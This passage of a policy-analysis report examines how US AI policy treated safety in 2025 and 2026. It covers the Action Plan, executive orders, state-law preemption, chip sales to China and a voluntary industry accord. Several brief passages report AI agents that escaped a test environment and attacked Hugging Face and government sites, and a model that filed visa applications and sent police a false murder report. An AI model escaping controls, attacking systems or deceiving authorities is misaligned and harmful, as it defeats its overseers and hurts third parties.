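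OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI put the need for pacing "at some point in the future" in its statement, which Mowshowitz reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic had already argued that the world should have the option of a temporary slowdown, according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. The letter called for no action from either company yet, so endorsing it required little of them.

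The bigger push for Altman seems to have come earlier that month, when OpenAI's own agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. By mid-September Altman was promising that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, though he insisted that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026).

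### What Amodei asked for in September

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for going further than before. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a large group of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

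He proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check its training as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law might forbid this. Third, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman soon made the same commitment.

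Amodei also explained why he had rejected a pause in 2023. He said researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of the time, so there was no good use for the extra time. He now thought a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers could see in detail how things go wrong in current models. His 2024 essay had left open the question of what to do with extra time.

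He kept the race half of the message. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he still wanted to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment and stop Chinese firms from copying American models. This position made the third step harder. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reported that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

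The companies then slowed down a little. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its strongest models in September after another security failure. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* covers both decisions). Six weeks is much shorter than the year or two he had hoped for, and smaller experiments continued. But Anthropic delayed without a deal binding its rivals, and version 3.0 of its policy would not have required it to do that.

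In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development, but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI changed its position on limits too. Pachocki had proposed on 22 November that developers agree on thresholds they would not cross until they could monitor their models better, and Altman endorsed the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman argued for limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, as did Brockman, who had helped launch a campaign against state rules 15 months earlier.

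There are reasons to be wary of these conversions. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before Amodei's second essay. Rules that slow everyone may also suit whoever is ahead. Mowshowitz, who supports pacing, complained that evaluators were not getting the full access the companies had promised, because the companies wanted to protect their trade secrets. Still, the delays are better evidence of sincerity than the essays, since a company that only wanted to look careful could have published essays without giving competitors time to catch up.

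### Who moved first?

OpenAI opposed binding duties before the US government did. It came out against SB 1047 five months before Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule, so it can't have been following the new administration. Its request for protection from state laws came after Trump's order and Vance's speech, and quoted both. By then OpenAI and the administration were repeating views they already shared. In Britain, ministers acted first, leaving the promised AI bill off their list of planned laws in July 2024, before OpenAI wrote to California opposing SB 1047.

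Anthropic lowered its demands before the government changed, but it kept asking for tests. It dropped its promise to pause about a year after Washington turned against caution, citing that shift as one reason.

The idea that officials faithfully repeated a message the companies had already edited fits some of the safety items. In their March 2025 letters to the White House, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asked it to prepare for a slowdown or said plainly that AI might escape human control. The administration was therefore not ignoring the letters when it left those two points out of its plan. But it had also received Anthropic's written request for required testing, a week before OpenAI's request for a voluntary scheme, and could choose between them.

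The events of autumn 2026 are harder to reconcile with the idea that governments faithfully repeated the companies' message. When the leading companies asked for a slower pace in September, Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The accord he signed with six companies later that month included some of Amodei's ideas about outside scrutiny, but only as voluntary promises.

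## What did the US AI Action Plan keep, and what did it leave out?

America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept more of the safety half than Vance's Paris speech suggested. It recommended research on how AI models work and how to control them, government tests for cyber and weapons risks, and a rule that federally funded laboratories buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. It left out loss of control, legal duties for AI developers, agreements with rivals and any willingness to slow down. The administration also departed from part of the race message in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let China buy advanced American chips.

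### From Biden's order to Trump's

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office. It was one of 78 measures he cancelled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He justified the cancellations with complaints about diversity programmes, the border, and climate rules, and gave no reason related to AI. He also told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind, so the October 2024 memorandum on AI came under review.

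Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and made it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He attached no safety condition to that goal, whereas Biden had wanted the country to lead in developing "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI".

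Trump's order told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or cancel whatever might obstruct the new policy. A safety measure could survive this review only if it didn't slow companies down or harm American dominance, so a voluntary testing body could pass much more easily than a reporting duty. Trump's order also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

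### A race without a finish line

The advisers published the plan on 23 July under the title *Winning the Race*. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, signed its introduction. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The three men argued that America and its allies had to win, "just like we won the space race", because whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The White House press release (2025) quoted Rubio as calling victory "non-negotiable".

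The space race had a finish line. Once Americans had walked on the Moon, their government could cut spending on further landings without losing what it had won. Trump's aim for AI, in the quotation printed at the front of the plan, is to "achieve and maintain" dominance that is "unquestioned and unchallenged". A country with that aim can never declare the race over, so it never reaches a point where it can give up some of its lead.

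The introduction ends with three principles that apply to the whole plan. The first two are that American workers should benefit and that AI should be free from ideological bias. The third is that the government should stop "malicious actors" from misusing or stealing American technology, and "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". That last phrase is the only part of the introduction that leaves room for a danger from AI itself. The word "dangerous" appears on the previous page, but it describes the Biden administration's actions. The introduction does not say what the government should do if its monitoring finds a danger from AI.

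A hand count of how often four words appear in the plan gives a rough idea of its emphasis. The count includes the title, contents list, headings, text and footnotes, but excludes compounds such as "cybersecurity" and "biosecurity".

| Word | Uses | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 46 | About half in the phrase "national security" |
| Race | 9 | Includes the title, and one use as a verb for what competitors do |
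| Dominance | 8 | Two are in the name of the National Energy Dominance Council |
| Safety | 1 | In "safety-critical" |

"Safe" also occurs once, in a footnote that gives the title of Biden's revoked order. The count shows that officials avoided the word "safety", much as Lutnick had when he renamed the US AISI the month before. The count is weak evidence about the policies, because the plan includes, under other names, several measures that Biden's officials would have called safety measures.

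### What the officials kept

Five of the plan's 30 headings cover matters close to the six safety items. The most surprising is "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Control is the study of how to stop a model from doing damage even if it misbehaves, and robustness is a model's ability to keep working properly when someone tries to trick it. Researchers worried about loss of control have been asking for years for money for interpretability and control research.

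America's AI Action Plan supports research into how AI models work because unpredictable models are hard to use in defence or anywhere else "where lives are at stake". It acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", and that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. The plan recommends a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and asks that the government's next research strategy cover the subject. It also proposes a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses, including in "use control".

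The purpose of the research affects when it is considered finished. A general needs a model that behaves predictably on the tasks the army gives it. Someone who fears loss of control also wants to know what a much more capable model would do when nobody was giving it tasks, and the plan gives no reason to keep funding that work. Military funding can still help, because the military has more money for research than the NIST testers, and a tool that reveals a hidden flaw works equally well whoever paid for it.

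The officials also wanted to build "an AI evaluations ecosystem". NIST and CAISI would write guidance so that federal agencies could test the AI they used, convene researchers at least twice a year, and help develop a science of measuring AI. Regulators should eventually "explore" using such tests when applying existing law to AI. The case for this was partly commercial, because better tests would help to sell the technology. Elsewhere in the plan, officials blamed slow adoption in fields such as healthcare on distrust and a lack of clear standards for reducing risk.

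The Action Plan's section on frontier models is the closest to Biden's memorandum. CAISI would test these models "in partnership with" their developers for national security risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan noted that because America led in AI, dangers found in American models were "likely to be a preview" of what its adversaries would soon possess. Testing is a sensible use of a lead because the leading country learns about dangers first, though early knowledge helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare.

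The plan addresses accidents in a section on incident response. Officials wanted to add AI to the procedures that government and industry already follow after a cyberattack, so that a failure would do less harm to essential services. They also proposed a centre, the AI-ISAC, through which operators of infrastructure such as power grids could share information on threats to AI systems. Developers would not have to report anything. The stated concern that systems might "fail" could include a model acting on its own, but the measures come from ordinary cybersecurity.

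The firmest safety measure concerns biology. Laboratories can order custom DNA from companies, and a terrorist with an AI model's help might order the pieces of a dangerous virus. The AI Action Plan recommends requiring every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that check both the requested sequences and the customer. It calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", and for a way for suppliers to share data on suspicious customers. Officials were therefore willing to impose a requirement when they took a danger seriously, but this one would apply to laboratories and, indirectly, DNA suppliers, not to the companies making the models.

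### What they left out

The AI Action Plan never describes AI escaping human control as a danger, although Biden's order and memorandum had both touched on it. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio came closest when they admitted that models are unpredictable, but they treated that as an obstacle to using AI. They asked CAISI to look for "backdoors and other malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems, as Lutnick had. They used the word "alignment" three times, but never in its technical sense. It referred to whether Chinese models follow the Communist Party's talking points, whether allies follow American export controls, and how governments and employers direct spending on training workers.

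The plan places no binding duties on frontier developers. The entry *2025 AI Action Plan* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, notes that the plan applies mainly to the government, and the law firm McDermott Will & Emery described its contents as "nonbinding policy goals" in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*. The plan recommends that agencies repeal rules that hinder AI and that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, reconsider investigations that burden it. It also encourages companies to release open models, while describing the choice as "fundamentally up to the developer". It does not discuss the fact that developers can't take back a model's published weights if the model turns out to be dangerous.

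The AI Action Plan put one condition on AI companies. The government would buy large language models only from developers whose systems were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The administration evidently did not object to conditions as such, and it could have used the same purchasing power, without a new law, to require companies to submit their models for testing before release.

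The AI Action Plan's approach to international coordination focuses almost entirely on allies. The plan criticizes bodies such as the United Nations and the G7 for promoting burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and Chinese companies for trying to shape standards for surveillance. It calls for American diplomats to argue for innovation and against authoritarian influence, and for allies to adopt American export controls under threat of tariffs. It does not propose talking to China about accidents, testing or limits. Altman had asked for such a dialogue a year earlier, and even Aschenbrenner had wanted an eventual deal with China.

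Finally, the officials had no plan to give up any of the American lead to make AI safer. They proposed turning the lead into "an enduring global alliance" of countries that use American chips, models and standards, but this would be a way of extending it.

### What had they carried out by late 2026?

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* counted 103 recommendations in the plan and found progress on a majority, though it described delivery on infrastructure, energy, procurement and exports as still under way. "Progress" is a generous measure because it can mean anything from a first meeting to a finished programme. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* highlighted new programmes in infrastructure, research, workforce development and enterprise technology.

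The administration gave some recommendations legal force immediately. Trump issued three executive orders alongside the plan, on exporting American AI, speeding up permits for data centres, and keeping "woke AI" out of the federal government (Stanford HAI, *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan*). None of the orders covered any of the six safety items. In December 2025 the White House budget office followed up with contract terms requiring language models sold to the government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral (Edwards, *White House AI Action Plan*, 2026).

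CAISI's testing is the best evidence that the Trump administration followed through on safety. The administration could have let the work lapse, but expanded it. However, some of the more than 40 evaluations CAISI had completed by May 2026 may predate the plan, and Biden's officials had signed the first two agreements with developers.

It did not expand the budget. The plan had also asked agencies to prioritise recruiting leading AI researchers, yet the White House forced out a CAISI director who had come from Anthropic. The centre's later silence, which the Associated Press described in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), did not strictly violate the plan. Officials had asked CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", but they had asked it only to test American frontier models, not to publish the results.

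The outcomes of the DARPA programme, the AI-ISAC and the DNA-screening rule are harder to establish. The plan gives no budget or deadline for any of them, so it is difficult to say whether any of them is late.

| Safety item | In the plan of July 2025 | Carried out by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting possible loss of control | No; models are "poorly understood" and may pose "unforeseen risks" | Nothing to carry out |
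| Government testing before release | Voluntary tests for national security risks; no mention of timing | Yes: more than 40 evaluations, some before release, but little published on American models |
| Public money for safety research | Yes, for interpretability, control and robustness; no sum | Unclear for DARPA; no increase in CAISI's budget |
| Binding duties on developers | No; fewer rules, apart from ideological neutrality in federal contracts | Contract terms on neutrality only |
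| International coordination | With allies on export controls and standards; not on handling the risks | Joint work on measuring AI through the renamed network of institutes |
| Readiness to slow down | No | Nothing to carry out |

### The campaign against state laws

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 took a moderate position on state AI laws, proposing to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules but saying that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws". This mattered for safety because, after Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement, states were the most likely source of binding rules for developers. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, and in September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

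On 11 December Trump signed a much more aggressive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that AI companies must be free from "cumbersome regulation" to win it. He objected to having 50 sets of state rules. His main example of a bad law was a Colorado act against discrimination by algorithms, which he said might force models to give false answers.

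The order attacked state laws in several ways:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" laws. States on the list would lose part of their remaining money from a federal broadband programme, and agencies would consider making other grants depend on a promise not to enforce such laws.
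- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The FTC would explain when its own ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that alter a model's "truthful outputs".
- White House advisers would draft a federal law to replace conflicting state ones.

Trump exempted some subjects from the proposed federal law, including child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. He did not list catastrophic risk among them, though he allowed for "other topics". A national reporting standard might have restored something like Biden's reporting duty, but Trump asked only for a proceeding to decide whether to adopt one.

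The order had mixed results. The Justice Department announced an AI task force on 9 January 2026 and later joined xAI in suing over Colorado's law. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one based on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version had lost "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The pressure may have helped weaken one state's law, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order.

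An executive order can't repeal a state law, and by late November 2026 Congress had passed no law to do so. In March the White House had published a framework for legislation that would set a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the FTC had voted to seek comments on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state ones. EPIC argued that the agency had no such authority.

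Members of Congress were meanwhile discussing a bargain that Trump had not offered. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* described a bipartisan draft that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and, for three years, bar states from regulating model development. Another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, when Democrats were about to take control of the House, the Democrat Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed that it set only a minimum standard, so that more protective state laws would survive.

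In October 2026 the attorney general, Todd Blanche, merged the Justice Department's task force into a larger body that coordinates cases against foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. One of its leaders said the department would also press companies to maintain internal safeguards over how their systems behave, which is closer to the safety half of the message than anything in the December order. But the new body still aims to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

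### Selling chips to China

If the administration had adopted only the race half of the message, it would have kept advanced chips away from China. Aschenbrenner, Altman and Amodei had all wanted export controls, and the AI Action Plan described "denying our foreign adversaries access" to advanced computing power as a matter of national security. The plan proposed using location checks to find smuggled chips and extending the controls to more of the parts that go into chipmaking machines.

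In practice, export controls were already looser than the plan's text. About a week before the plan came out, Nvidia said the government would let it resume selling China the H20, the chip whose export Anthropic had wanted to ban. In December 2025 Trump also agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. The following month the Commerce Department began judging licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

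H200 sales to China came with substantial conditions, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Sellers could send China and Macau at most half as many chips as they shipped to customers in the United States. A third party in the United States had to test the chips, and sellers had to pay a 25% tariff on eligible H200s that passed through the country. Chinese buyers had to follow screening procedures. Trump never allowed sales to China of Blackwell chips, the more advanced generation after the H200's.

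Officials nevertheless approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped", according to House committee records reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, traced 272,000 of these chips to four companies. More than half of those were for Tencent, which the Pentagon had listed in January 2025 as a company linked to China's military. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three unnamed people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

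Far fewer chips seem to have reached China. Deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, partly because the Chinese government also restricted imports to help its own chipmakers (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's family in the quarter to 25 October. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

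On 16 November the administration moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that planned to rent computing power to Chinese companies. The next day Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied hardest for the sales, had lost his job the week before.

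Kessler defended the H200 decision by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The plan's first page similarly defines the winner of the race as whoever has the largest ecosystem. If winning means that the world runs on American technology, a sale to Tencent can count as a gain, but if it means being first to build the most powerful systems, the sale helps a rival catch up. The hybrid message depends on the second meaning, because its third step requires a lead measured in time. The Chinese import restrictions also weaken Kessler's argument, since they suggest that Beijing was determined to develop its own chips even when it could buy American ones.

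The chip sales did no immediate harm to the safety half of the message, since the administration had no plan to use the US lead to proceed more cautiously. But a later government that wanted to slow down might have less time to do so. Trump's officials were also selective about the race half. On both state laws and chip sales, they chose the option that gave American companies more freedom to sell.

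### Real safety content, or safety in second place?

Several groups that wanted stronger safeguards praised parts of the plan. ARI, the advocacy group led by Brad Carson, identified six areas in which the plan would "increase oversight and mitigate risks" while preserving America's lead, and treated the research on interpretability and control as central. The Federation of American Scientists saw "many promising aspects" in the same research and in the management of national security risks, but objected to the limits on state regulation. Stanford HAI noted that the plan continued Biden's approach to evaluating models, but found no concrete plans for carrying out many of the provisions.

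The plan's text justifies this praise, since even a government mainly interested in winning had accepted that frontier models are poorly understood and that the state should test them. A year later, in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote that the plan's emphasis on national security "seems prescient" after big advances in models' cyber and autonomous abilities. They added that the White House's response to the resulting vulnerabilities had "veered" from the plan.

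Others focused on the purpose of the safety measures. Ford (2025) observed in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the plan treats AI dominance as the foundation of national security, which leaves little room for the idea that racing might itself make the country less secure. EPIC called the legislative framework of March 2026 "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The sociologist Alondra Nelson, quoted by Hendrix and Lennett (2026) in *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence*, described the administration's approach as "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement". She was referring to tools such as trade restrictions, industrial policy and the override of state laws. Her description also fits the contract terms on ideology well, since officials used them to regulate models for a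 purpose they cared about.

The two assessments are compatible, because a measure can be useful and still come second. They differ when officials must choose between safety and speed. The plan avoids that choice by recommending only safety measures that also help America compete or cost developers almost nothing. Trump did face it in the December order. State laws were by then the main source of binding safety duties on American developers, and he responded by moving to challenge such laws in court and threatening the states' funding, with no federal duty to replace them.

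## Did dangerous incidents bring the safety half back in 2026?

Dangerous incidents brought parts of the safety half back in 2026, mostly as promises. The Trump administration arranged to examine strong models before release, began to talk about AI systems doing things nobody had asked them to do, and opened a channel with China for AI incidents. But by early December no federal law required developers to test a model, report an accident or delay a release, and Trump still refused to slow development.

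### The events that put pressure on Washington

In the spring, Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed officials because it could carry out cyberattacks, though they still imagined a person choosing the target. In July, agents built by OpenAI escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI's models also targeted government websites in Australia and the United States. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish report that draws on Axios, describes two more cases that became public in October. Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications through a public web form. The department had not processed any of them. Police in Philadelphia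 said Claude had sent them a false report of a killing.

Lutnick's focus on "demonstrable risks" had put concerns about loss of control at a disadvantage as long as nobody could point to an example. After July 2026, people could point to agents that had acted against their developer's intentions, although the agents came nowhere near taking over the internet. According to OpenAI's own report on the incident, the company discovered the agents' role a week after the attack ended.

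### The June order

Trump signed his first response on 2 June, before the Hugging Face attack, so it addressed that spring's worry about cyberattacks. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several departments 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models".

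The departments also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The partners would include companies that run critical infrastructure, which could use the model to find weak points in their systems before attackers had the model.

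Developers don't have to take part, and Trump added that nothing in these provisions authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The binding instructions are for his own officials, who must strengthen government networks, set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, and prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Earlier drafts had set 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The signed order cut this to 30 days, which is why Defense One titled its article *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

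Biden's 2023 order required companies to report their test results but gave officials no right to examine a model. Trump's order lets officials examine a model for a month, but only if the developer agrees. Biden's order selected models by computing power, which anyone could check but which is only a rough guide to danger. Trump's order selects them by what they can do, which is better in principle, but the measure is secret and covers only cyberattacks. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not count as a covered frontier model unless it was also highly capable at hacking.

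*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for Congress by the Congressional Research Service, named three ways the scheme could miss dangerous models: major developers might decline to join, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. It also noted that the order relied on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse. The order does tell the budget office to look for grant money for AI that detects software vulnerabilities, but that is cybersecurity research, not work on controlling AI.

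The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raised a separate objection, that the NSA helps set the standard for a covered model and then rules on whether a model meets it, so nobody outside government can catch a mistake. The federation proposed adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers for money. This would take extra time and staff, but the centres already have secure facilities and government contracts.

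The briefing for Congress also mentions, in a single clause, that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. This was the most forceful federal action of the year, and it is hard to reconcile with a policy of voluntary cooperation. It shows that officials were willing to halt the use of a model when they were alarmed enough. But they stopped access to a finished model rather than slowing development, and the company was already in dispute with the administration. They also announced no rule for when they would do the same to other developers.

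### A framework that outsiders could not read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the White House discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. In November the White House was still declining to hand over documents about the framework.

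Keeping the cyber tests themselves secret makes sense, since a published test might help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass it. But this does not explain why the public cannot know which companies have joined, how long they let officials examine their models, or what happens when officials find a problem. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept its side of the agreement.

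### The accord of 29 September

After the summer's break-ins, Trump invited the heads of the largest AI companies to the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord there, which Trump called "morally binding". Duball described the accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

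The signatories promised four layers of oversight, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). They would monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and use, and prevent the models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked and fix any faults. An independent outside auditor would also assess the controls, and an independent board committee would receive reports from the team and the auditor.

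The promise about hacking and unintended access goes beyond anything in the 2025 AI Action Plan, which asked officials to look for hidden malicious behaviour only in adversaries' models. In the accord, the White House accepted that an American company's model might do harm without a human attacker, and that its developer should prevent this.

The four layers closely resemble how the United States regulates company accounts. Listed companies must have internal financial controls, an outside auditor and an independent audit committee, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord borrows this structure without the legal penalties, and mentions legislation only as something that might make sense "over time".

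The accord revives a method the Biden administration used in 2023, when it obtained voluntary safety commitments from similar companies. This version is more specific about who should check the work, namely outside auditors and board committees. But unlike the companies' Seoul pledge of 2024, none of its four layers commits a company to stop if the checks go badly.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could expose them to legal trouble. Crowell & Moring noted that plaintiffs had already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to "pace" development. Amodei had anticipated this problem when he asked for government help with joint limits.

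### "Super intelligence" becomes the official term

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". The order covers official correspondence and non-statutory documents, but does not change existing regulations or contracts. It gave officials 60 days to draft a legal definition. It places no requirements on AI companies, though contractors may have to adapt their paperwork. In a poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

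Aschenbrenner used "superintelligence" only for systems much smarter than people, but under Trump's order the term also covers the chatbot that helps citizens find federal services on America.gov. This makes it harder for officials to repeat his warning about AI beyond human control, because they no longer have a separate word for it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to keep the country ahead in AI and make sure that the public benefits. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. He is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, in Trump's first term. Clayton's three deputies run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology research and the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national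 intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). JD Vance, who had told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety, is also a member.

The Force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, due in the first half of February 2027. Under its charter, the Force is to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards, the Hindustan Times reported. It is also to consider the consequences of excessive regulation. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the Force is to recommend improvements "under existing authorities", which suggests that officials were not planning on new powers from Congress.

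At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The study's three subjects are cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). No earlier document of Trump's second term had given the control of AI models such prominence. But David Sacks, who leads the council, had worried that overzealous testing would slow the industry down.

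The Force made its first demand before that meeting, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. Clayton and his colleagues told all AI companies to report incidents involving their models promptly and to repair the damage. They said that reporting was not optional and that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this "a rare effort" by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

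As Axios noted, though, the statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement. Biden's reporting duty was legally binding, but it covered training plans and test results, while the Force wanted reports of accidents. The old rule might therefore not have required anyone to report the visa applications. Still, within 21 months of abolishing compulsory reporting, the administration was considering a new form of it.

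### Dates for the promises

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when members of the Force met the signatories and agreed on one. CNA (2026) reported the details from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for implementing its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

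The White House said the controls should "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" so that models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways". Unlike in the AI Action Plan, the White House used "alignment" roughly as safety researchers do.

The dates make it easier to check whether a company is following the accord, since it either has an auditor on 31 December or does not, but they do not make the accord enforceable. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that still called the accord "nonbinding" after the meeting. Each company also chooses its own auditor, and neither the accord's four layers nor the new dates require it to publish the auditor's findings.

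### "The risk of not being first"

The administration kept talking about the race. The White House's announcement of the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), listed keeping the United States "the global leader in AI innovation" among its aims. In late September, after a summer of break-ins, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

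Clayton's best-known remark, "The risk of not being first is high", comes from an interview with the Wall Street Journal on 3 October, the day before Trump announced the Force. Quoted alone, it supports only the race half of the message. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) gives the rest of the quotation, in which Clayton said that falling behind would increase the risks, particularly from adversaries, and that "being first will better enable us to address those risks".

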